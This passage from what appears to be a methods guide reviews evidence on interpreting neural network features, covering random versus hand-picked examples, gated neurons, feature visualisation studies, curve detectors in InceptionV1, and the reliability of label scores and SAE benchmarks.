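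An author who picks features for a figure adds a second selection to this one. If only one feature in a hundred in Bloom's dictionary had a clear set of top examples, there would still be about 246 clear features, enough for twenty figures with a dozen in each. Those figures would look much the same if 90 features in a hundred were clear. If the author instead draws 12 features at random and all 12 are clear, the same formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of features that are unclear.

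The sentence in a paper that explains how the authors chose their features matters more than the figure. "Randomly selected" supports a claim about the whole dictionary, but "representative" does so only if the authors explain how they know the features are representative.

### The BERT neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

The BERT neuron whose top sentences changed between Quora and Wikipedia is number 221 in the model's last layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at its top sentences in a collection of novels. In those, somebody takes an object out of something, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat, so the neuron now had three convincing but unrelated meanings.

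To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. The datasets were Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and the novels. The team represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a marker at its start, and treated each number as a neuron. They then collected sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top sentences for a random direction, which is a weighted mixture of all 768 neurons with no special role in the model. The rest held sentences drawn at random.

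Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set of sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The result for random directions is the most damaging, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces sets of top sentences as coherent as a single neuron's. A coherent set is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. At the 14% rate, someone who browsed 24,576 sets of ten random sentences would find a pattern in about 3,400 of them.

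The first of three explanations that Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the four datasets occupy different regions of activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset and have different subjects.

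That explains why the pattern changes between datasets, but not why there is a pattern at all. The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a subject. To test this, the team compared the distances among each set of top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two groups of distances overlapped more for directions where the annotators had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for those where they had not (0.010). Both scores are low, so proximity probably explains only part of the patterns.

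A few odd sentences also recur across neurons. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top places. The illusion persisted when the team removed these questions.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25 sets.

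Some directions did carry a stable meaning. The team sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none by chance. But a sentence usually involves several concepts, so even a real, stable meaning can be hard to recognise from the top ten sentences.

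It is unclear how far this applies to modern feature pages, because the study examined neurons and random directions in one model from 2018, using a single summary of each sentence, while an SAE aims to find directions with one meaning each. Feature 2936 can't have this problem, because it responds to single tokens before BERT-like clusters of similar sentences could form. The examples still depend on the dataset, though, and each of the three "sampling" pages uses a different source (OpenWebText, SlimPajama or chat logs). Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which most feature pages don't allow.

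### Neurons that need four lists of examples

Ranking examples by activation can also hide the clearest thing a neuron does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports a case in OLMo-7B that results from how recent language models compute neuron activations.

A neuron in GPT-2 computes one number from its input and passes it through a function that removes nearly all of the negative part. OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which compute two numbers, x_gate and x_in. In OLMo and Llama the activation is

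Swish(x_gate) × x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

Swish(x) is close to x when x is large and positive, and slightly below zero when x is negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. A gated neuron's activation is Swish(x) times a second number. Each of the two can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations of signs, and the neuron may do something different in each. Two of the combinations give a positive activation, but an ordinary list of top examples mixes them and ranks them by size.

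GLUScope is a website and a set of data files that show the four combinations separately. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens from its public training data. For each neuron, they recorded how often each combination occurred and which 16 texts gave the most extreme values for that combination. Their main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its output weights raise the score of the word "again", so one might expect the top examples to be places where "again" is about to appear.

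| x_gate | x_in | Activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 3.48 | No pattern: "door", part of "volcanoes" |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −5.12 | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | No pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, up to 1.58 | "Again" is the next word or would fit, as after "once" |

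The expected pattern appears only in the bottom row. That combination occurs on 17% of tokens, and its activations are small because Swish of a negative number is small. To reach 1.58, x_in must be below −5. A normal page would rank the examples from the top row first, and a reader who saw "door" and "volcanoes" would give up on the neuron. Readers in this section's earlier cases find too much meaning in top examples, but here they would miss a meaning that exists.

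The weights suggest an explanation for the bottom row. The gate and input weights both correspond to the opposite of "again", so both numbers are negative when the residual stream already promotes the word, and the neuron then promotes it further. Gerstner and Schütze also expected, based on the weights, that the two numbers would usually have the same sign, but the second row, where the signs differ, accounts for 68% of tokens.

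One neuron cannot show how often ordinary lists miss something like this. The GLUScope website deliberately covers only a few selected neurons, so it has a version of the figure problem. But the data files cover every neuron in the model, and making a page for another one takes less than a minute. A reader could draw 50 neurons at random and count how many have a clear pattern in a combination that the usual ranking would miss. SAE features like those in Bloom's dictionary do not need this check, because they have no gate and their activations are never negative.

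### How well people read feature visualisations

Pages for vision models have often shown feature visualisations beside the top photographs or instead of them. Between 2020 and 2023, a group based mainly in Tübingen tested what people learn from each kind of image. The early experiments all used InceptionV1 and a visualisation method that Olah and two colleagues published in 2017. The findings from these experiments are evidence about that method, and better methods now exist.

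In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same feature at different places in an image. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. The references were either feature visualisations or the photographs that activated the channel most, which were included only as a baseline. Participants were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

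The same study tested whether hand-picking neurons matters. Participants did slightly better on neurons that experts had picked as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This offers only limited reassurance about the figures in papers on InceptionV1, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the activation range, and a neuron with several meanings can still be easy to judge at the extremes. The experiment also had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

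Olah and colleagues argue that the advantage of visualisations is that they show what causes a neuron to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, made two versions with a square covering a different patch in each, and asked participants which version would activate the neuron more. Someone who knows that the neuron responds to eyes should choose the version with the eyes visible.

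Participants scored 67% with visualisations and between 66% and 67% with photographs and other alternatives. People with no reference images scored 60%, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Even two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did not get a clear advantage from visualisations.

Geirhos and colleagues, whose altered network displayed a doughnut for a feather neuron, also manipulated visualisations in a second way. Visualisations usually push a neuron's activation far above anything a photograph produces. The team added units to a ResNet-50 network that stay inactive until the activation passes that natural limit. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Somebody would have to build such a network on purpose, but ordinary networks have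 the same gap between the activations produced by visualisations and by photographs.

Newer methods have improved the pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a method called MACO and tested it on a version of the covered-patch task with 191 recruits. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the same method, analyses data from 174 participants and reports that the choice of visualisation affected how often people answered correctly. The neurons came from the output layer, where each stands for a named class, and no group saw photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new pictures work as well as top examples for neurons in the middle of a network. For *VITAL* (2025), 58 people described visualisations in their own words, and their descriptions matched the intended concept more closely for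 VITAL's images than for those of other methods.

A more recent result casts doubt on these scores. In much of this research, participants saw the images that activate the neuron least as well as those that activate it most. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues suspected that participants were answering by elimination, so they replaced the top images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

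An earlier study had ranked the ResNet-50 as the more interpretable of the two, with 83% against 80%. The order reverses when each network is measured from its own baseline. Borowski and colleagues' scores of 82% and 92% are probably too high for the same reason. Their comparison still seems to hold, because they also tested people who saw a single top image and none of the least activating ones, and those people also did better with photographs, by 73% to 65%.

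Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with harder tasks, in which people had to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph or describe the feature in writing. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers with 377 participants. The participants' confidence ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, yet they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. Six models are too few for a precise correlation, but feeling that a feature's meaning is obvious from its page is weak evidence of having understood it.

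### When a hand-picked example is enough

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that a striking picture produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, and that inspecting pictures can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believed. They repeat an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. A neuron that responds to random static may have a plain grey square as its computed "optimal" input, although the images that activate it look nothing like a grey square. They recommend stating a hypothesis that could turn out false, testing it with measurements, and running controlled experiments with people.

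Olah and Jermyn disagree in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* about how much measurement a young field needs. A number is useful only if it tracks the property of interest, and in interpretability nobody is sure which numbers do. They mention a change to their dictionary training method that looked promising in the summary statistics but turned out to be a mistake when they looked at the features.

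Olah and Jermyn also argue that some observations are convincing without statistics. When Robert Hooke drew cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century, the pattern was too detailed to be noise and too unlike a lens flare to come from the microscope. His drawing would have been just as convincing if he had first examined hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them. Olah and Jermyn call this the signal of structure, and their neural network example is the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors.

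The argument holds only if the structure could not have come from anywhere else. Olah and Jermyn give saliency maps as an example that fails this condition. These heat maps show which parts of an image supposedly influenced a network's decision, and they can look detailed because the photograph itself is detailed. Leavitt and Morcos use the same example to argue against visual evidence in general. They cite an experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before after researchers reset the network's weights.

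Top examples can fail the condition too, because their structure may come from the text or from the way the model groups similar sentences. The BERT sets for random directions had plenty of real structure, but it did not come from the direction the annotators were examining. The weights between curve detectors are safer evidence because they are part of the network, and readers can inspect them without relying on a dataset.

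The top examples for feature 2936 probably show that it responds to the word "sampling". If the feature activates most strongly on that word in all 20 examples, drawn from 3.1 million tokens of general web text, chance cannot explain the pattern. The dataset cannot explain it either, since most of those tokens have nothing to do with sampling. The examples would still show that the feature responds to the word even if an author had searched all 24,576 features to find this one.

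The defence therefore applies to claims that something exists, such as a feature that responds to "sampling" or a pattern in the weights between curve detectors. It does not cover what the pattern means, and Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights. Nor does it support claims that the feature responds to nothing else, that most features in the dictionary are as clear, or that GPT-2 uses this feature to choose its next word.

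## Sampling the full activation range and testing new inputs

A reader needs random examples from every level of activation to learn how a feature behaves below its strongest activations, and then new inputs that the dataset may not contain. The 2020 study of InceptionV1's curve detectors used both methods on one neuron, 3b:379. The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons in layer 3b but spent months.

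### Four claims about one neuron

Each curve neuron in layer 3b responds most to curves of one orientation. The statement "these neurons detect curves" combines four claims that need different tests.

| Claim | Meaning | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve raises the activation, and not something that often appears beside curves | Feature visualisation, and tracing which earlier neurons raised the activation on a given photograph |
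| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves with known properties |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Labelling photographs from every level of activation |
| Family | Together, the curve neurons cover every orientation | Rotating images and recording which neurons respond |

The causality claim needs a separate test because many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, and a clock detector would have the same top examples. The team therefore took each neuron in the preceding layer, 3a, and multiplied its activation on a photograph by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. These products add up to the activation of 3b:379, apart from a constant, so they show which earlier neurons were responsible. The team then generated an image that activates those neurons, and for the clocks and other strong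 examples it showed a curve. Layer 3a also has curve detectors, so the test depends partly on whether those have been explained correctly.

### Labelling images without seeing the activations

Neuron 3b:379 activates in 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Most of those activations are weak, and the number of images falls exponentially as the activation rises. A random sample would contain almost no strong activations, so the team divided the range into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number of images at random from each. The range included negative values, which the network sets to zero before the next layer.

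One member of the team then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves (too flat, for instance, or interrupted by an angle), images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The sorter did not see the activations, because someone who knows that an image came from the top bin is likely to find a curve in it.

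The groups separated cleanly by activation. The strongest activations came from clear curves and weaker ones from imperfect curves. Images near zero mostly showed straight lines or nothing curved, and the most negative values came from curves facing the wrong way. If the neuron had also responded moderately to fur, for example, the middle bins would have contained furry images without curves.

Some images that activated the neuron were labelled "no curve". After hundreds of images, the labeller had started to see afterimages of curves and could no longer judge the faint ones. The team traced the activations back to layer 3a and found subtle curves in many of these images, so they called the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. They may be right, but the second check was not blind, and the claim that the neuron detects curves people miss could be used to dismiss almost any exception.

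A machine-learning paper would normally include a precision-recall curve here. Precision would be the share of images above a given activation that show a curve, and recall would be the share of all images with curves that are above that activation. The team left it out because measuring recall requires counting the curves among the images where the neuron is inactive or barely active, which are the vast majority. Suppose a million image patches include 2,000 real curves and the neuron responds strongly to 1,800 of them, so true recall is 90%. If the person labelling wrongly marks 1% of the other 998,000 patches as curves, those 9,980 errors would look like misses and lower the measured recall to 15%.

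The team instead measured how much each group contributes to the neuron's average activation. An activation level a that occurs with probability p(a) contributes a × p(a), so strong activations count for more and the many zeros add nothing. Curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total. The team considers this a conservative measure and attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. But that is a lot to attribute to error, so the blind labels do not establish purity without the evidence from layer 3a.

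### Drawing inputs that the dataset lacks

Photographs do not come with measurements of the curves in them, so the team wrote a program that draws curves of any radius and orientation. The best drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and had much the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's feature visualisation. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made little difference, which supports the generality claim.

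The drawings also included angles, which resemble curves but have two straight sides and a corner. Angles activated the neuron less than curves did, and mostly when one side lay along the line that a curve of the right orientation would follow. The activation rose steadily as the team rounded the corner. The neuron therefore responds partly to straight edges, but more strongly to curves. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

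To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the team rotated images and found that as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. But when they used drawn curves, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that layer 3b covers. Other neurons partly fill these gaps. The team called them double curve detectors because they respond to two very different orientations.

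*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) returned to these gaps with the same public model. A double curve detector could be two features sharing one neuron, so Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers, collected example photographs from ten equal bands of activation, and tested the features with drawn curves like those used in 2020. Some features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The family claim is therefore more accurate for feature directions than for neurons, where it was only roughly true.

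One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a fault in the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activations. The leftover feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger, as expected if the suspicion was right. Gorton numbers this neuron 359 in the text but 349 in the figure caption. A reader can check which is correct by running drawn curves through both neurons.

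The work also depended on using exactly the same model as the 2020 study. Gorton compared a popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found small differences in one normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Anyone using the uncorrected copy might have failed to find the curve detectors and wrongly blamed the 2020 study. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not try to show that its examples are typical, so although it is good evidence that the missing detectors exist, it is weak evidence about SAE features in general.

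### Using the same procedure on text

A reader who has downloaded a language model and a dictionary of its features can check whether a feature's label fits across its full activation range. A program runs the model on a large sample of text, records every position where the feature is active, and divides the range of activations from zero to the maximum into bands. The reader draws perhaps 20 random positions from each band, mixes in some where the feature is inactive, and decides whether the label fits each position without seeing its activation.

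The results then need weighting, because the bands differ greatly in size. Suppose the lowest band holds 80% of the active positions, and the label fits 40% of the examples there and every example in the other bands. The label then fits 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52% of active positions. If the average activation is 0.5 in the lowest band and 3 in the others, the label accounts for 76% of the total activation. The first percentage measures how often the label is right when the feature is active. The second is closer to the measure in the curve study. EleutherAI, in a 2024 post on automated labelling, used bands that each hold a tenth of the active positions, which makes the weighting unnecessary but takes fewer examples from the strongest activations.

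Recomputed activations can be badly wrong if the input lacks the special token that marks the start of a text. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reran GPT-2 Small without this token on snippets stored by Neuronpedia, and the resulting activations had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones. Adding the token raised the correlation to 0.98. When it was missing, the first word of each snippet took its place and produced an enormous activation.

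The reader then writes new inputs. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "Please don't stop" and "it won't stop raining" should activate it. Near misses each change one thing. "Do not stop" tests whether the contraction matters, "don't quit" tests whether the word "stop" matters, and "the bus stop" tests whether the negative matters. EleutherAI also placed words that activate a feature among 19 random tokens. If the feature is still active there, it depends on the word, not its context.

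Texts that activate features with similar directions are another source of near misses. They are useful because someone who believes a label tends to think of examples that confirm it.

### Precision and recall of a label

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that predicts where the feature is active. Two numbers describe how well it does:

- Precision is the share of positions fitting the label where the feature is active.
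- Recall is the share of the feature's active positions that fit the label.

Suppose the "stop" feature is active on 400 of a million tokens of text. The word "stop" occurs 2,000 times: 250 times after "don't" (the feature is active on 240 of these), 150 times after "won't" (active on 120) and 1,600 times elsewhere (active on 20). The other 20 activations are on other words.

| Label | Positions that fit | Active among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
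|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 2,000 | 380 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 250 | 240 | 96% | 60% | 0.74 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 400 | 360 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

F1 combines the two numbers as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

The first label is too broad and the second is too narrow. Top examples can easily lead to the narrow label, since the 20 strongest activations may all follow "don't". EleutherAI found that labels written from top examples alone were narrower than labels written from a random sample of active positions, and scored worse across the whole activation range.

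Random text is a poor way to catch the first mistake. Only 1,620 of the 999,600 inactive tokens are the word "stop", so a random sample of 20 would include one about 3% of the time. The label "stop" would usually get a perfect score on such a test, even though a single near miss such as "the bus stop" would show that the label is too broad. A feature page that lists only active positions also can't give evidence about precision, only about recall.

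Some papers swap the two terms. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, treats each SAE feature as the classifier and the known feature as the truth. There, the 19% in the first row would be recall and the 95% would be precision, though F1 would be the same. Precision and recall figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers use the terms the same way.

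### Features that are inactive when they should be active

In 2024, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, published an early test by Turner, Jermyn and Batson of whether features respond to everything their labels cover. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to the concepts of four well-known Claude 3 Sonnet features. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely for them to test its feature. The other three features were inactive on most of the snippets that were clearly about their concepts. For example, the "brain sciences" feature was inactive throughout a passage about nerve fibres regrowing in the central nervous system.

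The cause of these misses is unclear. The feature may fail to detect some passages it should, or "brain sciences" may be too broad a name for a feature that very reliably detects something narrower. The three researchers found other features that were active on some of the missed passages, including one that responds near the word "brain", so several features may together cover the topic.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the problem by not using labels. Their sensitivity score is the share of texts similar to a feature's examples that also activate the feature. For each feature, they collected ten top examples and five other snippets, sampled from the rest in a way that favored strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini read all 15 and wrote ten new, similar texts, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature.

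They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Each feature's score is rough because it comes from only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.75 would score 0.5 or less about 8% of the time, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores suggest. Such a feature would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

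Poorly written test texts could have produced the same result. To check, people blindly compared 62 of the failed texts, along with further real examples, to the feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the further real examples. The features were therefore failing to activate on texts that people would expect to activate them.

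Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, because they were too rare or needed more context than the short snippets gave. The averages therefore describe the more common and simpler features, and the sensitivity of the rest is unknown.

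One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has features for mathematics and for algebra. A passage about algebra should activate both, but training penalises the SAE for every active feature. If the direction for algebra also includes what algebra shares with the rest of mathematics, the SAE can represent algebra with that feature alone and leave the mathematics feature inactive. The mathematics feature's top examples would still all be about mathematics, so a reader couldn't detect the gap from them. A reader can look for absorption by writing texts about each branch of a subject and noting which other features are active where the general one is not.

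The usual benchmark for absorption uses the first letters of words. A feature for words starting with S might be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word represents its first letter instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how researchers first find the features that best predict a word's first letter. They count a word as fully absorbed if all of these features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the model's first-letter signal.

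Confusingly, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite case, in which features for apple, banana and pear collapse into one for fruit. Their formula for when this happens follows from counting costs. Say that k related concepts are present at once, that each differs from their shared direction by a part of squared length α², and that every active feature costs λ. Separate features cost kλ. One shared feature costs λ plus an error of kα², which is cheaper when

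λ > α² × k / (k − 1).

With two concepts the threshold is 2α², and with ten it is about 1.1α², so larger families merge under a weaker penalty. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang, Yuan and their co-authors tried. Real dictionaries are less regular than these settings, but the calculation explains why a feature labelled "apple" may respond to bananas.

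Another cause of gaps is specific to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. They measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature active on a text was still active on a paraphrase. Dictionary size had little effect, but for features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128.

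Allowing more active features (a larger k) makes each one less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the scores near the cutoff getting closer together as k grows, so that a small change in wording reorders them. In one case, a feature in 128th place, the last to qualify, fell to 155th after the text was paraphrased. Features closest to the cutoff were lost 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6%. Adding a training term that keeps active features ranked above competing ones raised sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 in GPT-2, but made no real difference in Gemma 2 9B.

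These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls in larger dictionaries and rises when more features are active. The tests differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues concentrated on less frequent features, used dictionaries of at most 12,288 features for the GPT-2 comparison, and averaged each text's activations into one list before applying the SAE. It isn't clear which difference matters, so readers who need a feature's sensitivity should measure it in the dictionary they are using.

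Paraphrasing is a better test of labels about meaning, such as "requests for medical advice", than of labels about words. GPT-2's feature 2936 responds to the word "sampling", so a paraphrase that replaces the word should leave the feature inactive, and this wouldn't be evidence against the label.

### Automated scores for labels

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so researchers have language models do it. A model reads a label and some text, and its success at predicting the feature's activations becomes the label's score. The common methods differ in what the model has to predict:

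- **Simulation:** the model estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
- **Detection:** the model picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that fit the label.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that it could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. In a fourth method, generation, a model writes texts from the label and the tester counts how many activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts the model for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that clearly show the described pattern. Generation tests precision directly, and EleutherAI found that a significant share of labels failed it.

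Chen found that a label can get a high score without being good. On Neuronpedia, the stored fuzzing tests for one GPT-2 dictionary use 17-token passages, cut so that the strongest activation is nearly always on the ninth token. Correct marks almost always include the ninth token, while incorrect marks almost never do. A rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, counting active and inactive passages equally, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the scoring.

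Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the scoring program's code and guess some settings. If the incorrect marks were in random places instead, the rule's accuracy drops to 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models. Another rule, which only counts the marks, reaches 96.9% and does not depend on that guess. EleutherAI's newer program, delphi, centres fewer passages, but when Chen built tests with it, the labelling model had already seen 10 of the 50 active test passages for each feature.

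The scorers may not have used this shortcut. Following the ninth-token rule and reading the label would give different answers on very few stored items, and on those the language models rarely followed the rule. Chen also scored 49 features with a commercial model, first on the stored passages and then on passages cut at random places. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the passages also differed in length and in other ways. The ranking of the features stayed fairly similar (correlation 0.73), so published rankings may be sound even where the scores are too high.

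Chen proposes comparing each score with that of the best rule that doesn't use the labels, on the same items, and with the scorer's own result when the labels are shuffled between features. On the passages cut at random places, shuffling the labels reduced the commercial model's score from 0.331 to 0.013, so that score did depend on the labels. A reader can run the shuffled comparison on any scoring method in an afternoon.

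Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models while changing the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable scoring method overall. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording of the label changed.

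Averages over many features were much more stable than scores for individual features. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance, except when scored by fuzzing. The study used only 320,000 tokens from each source, and larger samples might give more stable results. Even so, a label's score on a single feature page is weak evidence about that label, and the selection in a figure showing "the ten most interpretable features" may depend heavily on chance.

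A low score may also result from a bad label for a clear feature. For that reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the methods to work without written labels.

### Benchmarks for whole dictionaries

Papers that introduce a new kind of SAE usually support it with scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking their scores during SAE training, and applying some of them to artificial data with known features.

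Two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the features most associated with gender. At some settings, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. It also gave lower scores to better-trained SAEs, and at its usual setting its scores had almost no relation to how closely a dictionary matched the true features.

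The most reliable test was sae-probes, which measures how well a handful of features can classify text on 113 datasets. On one Gemma dictionary, its score varied by only 0.2% between seeds. The automated label score was also fairly steady for a whole dictionary. But a difference between two single runs must be at least 0.016 to mean much, so an increase from 0.84 to 0.85 is too small to show an improvement.

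The benchmark mostly could not detect small differences between similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, which does not require the features to be interpretable. The audit left out SAEBench's absorption test because it diagnoses a specific fault, so that test's reliability is still unknown. Evaluations of vision SAEs have a similar problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures did not correlate with one another, so a paper's conclusion could depend on which one it reports.

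### Second meanings that the scores miss

Even a reliable score can miss a feature's second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. If the test passages are a random sample of text, they will probably mention neither. The label "Socrates" then correctly predicts no activity in any passage and gets a perfect score. Drawing some passages from the feature's active positions reveals the missing meaning only if some of them mention Los Angeles.

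Zhang and Wang's alternative always uses the full activation range. Each question presents one passage with low activation, one with medium and one with high, and a language model must order them using only the label. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. If the high passage is about Los Angeles and the medium one about Socrates, the label "Socrates" leads to the wrong order. To test the method, Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial features and wrote a wrong label for each, with the high and medium activations swapped. Their method ranked the correct label above the wrong one every time, while methods that check only whether a feature is active did so for at most 22 of the 80.

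They then scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs, and compared the quarter that account for the largest share of activation with the rest. Accuracy on the questions was 61.8% for the top quarter and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small but unhelpful, because the features that matter most to an explanation of the model's activations are slightly harder to label. It did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, one of which is JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope.

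The top quarter also contained more near-duplicates. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, feature 41902 is active on "the" and feature 46571 on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but on the same token only seven times, so each would look like a separate, clearly labelled feature on its own page. Yet their directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations made "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. A reader who examined only feature 41902 would find a good label for when it is active but would not learn that another feature has much the same effect in other contexts.

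## Testing causal claims by intervention and against random baselines

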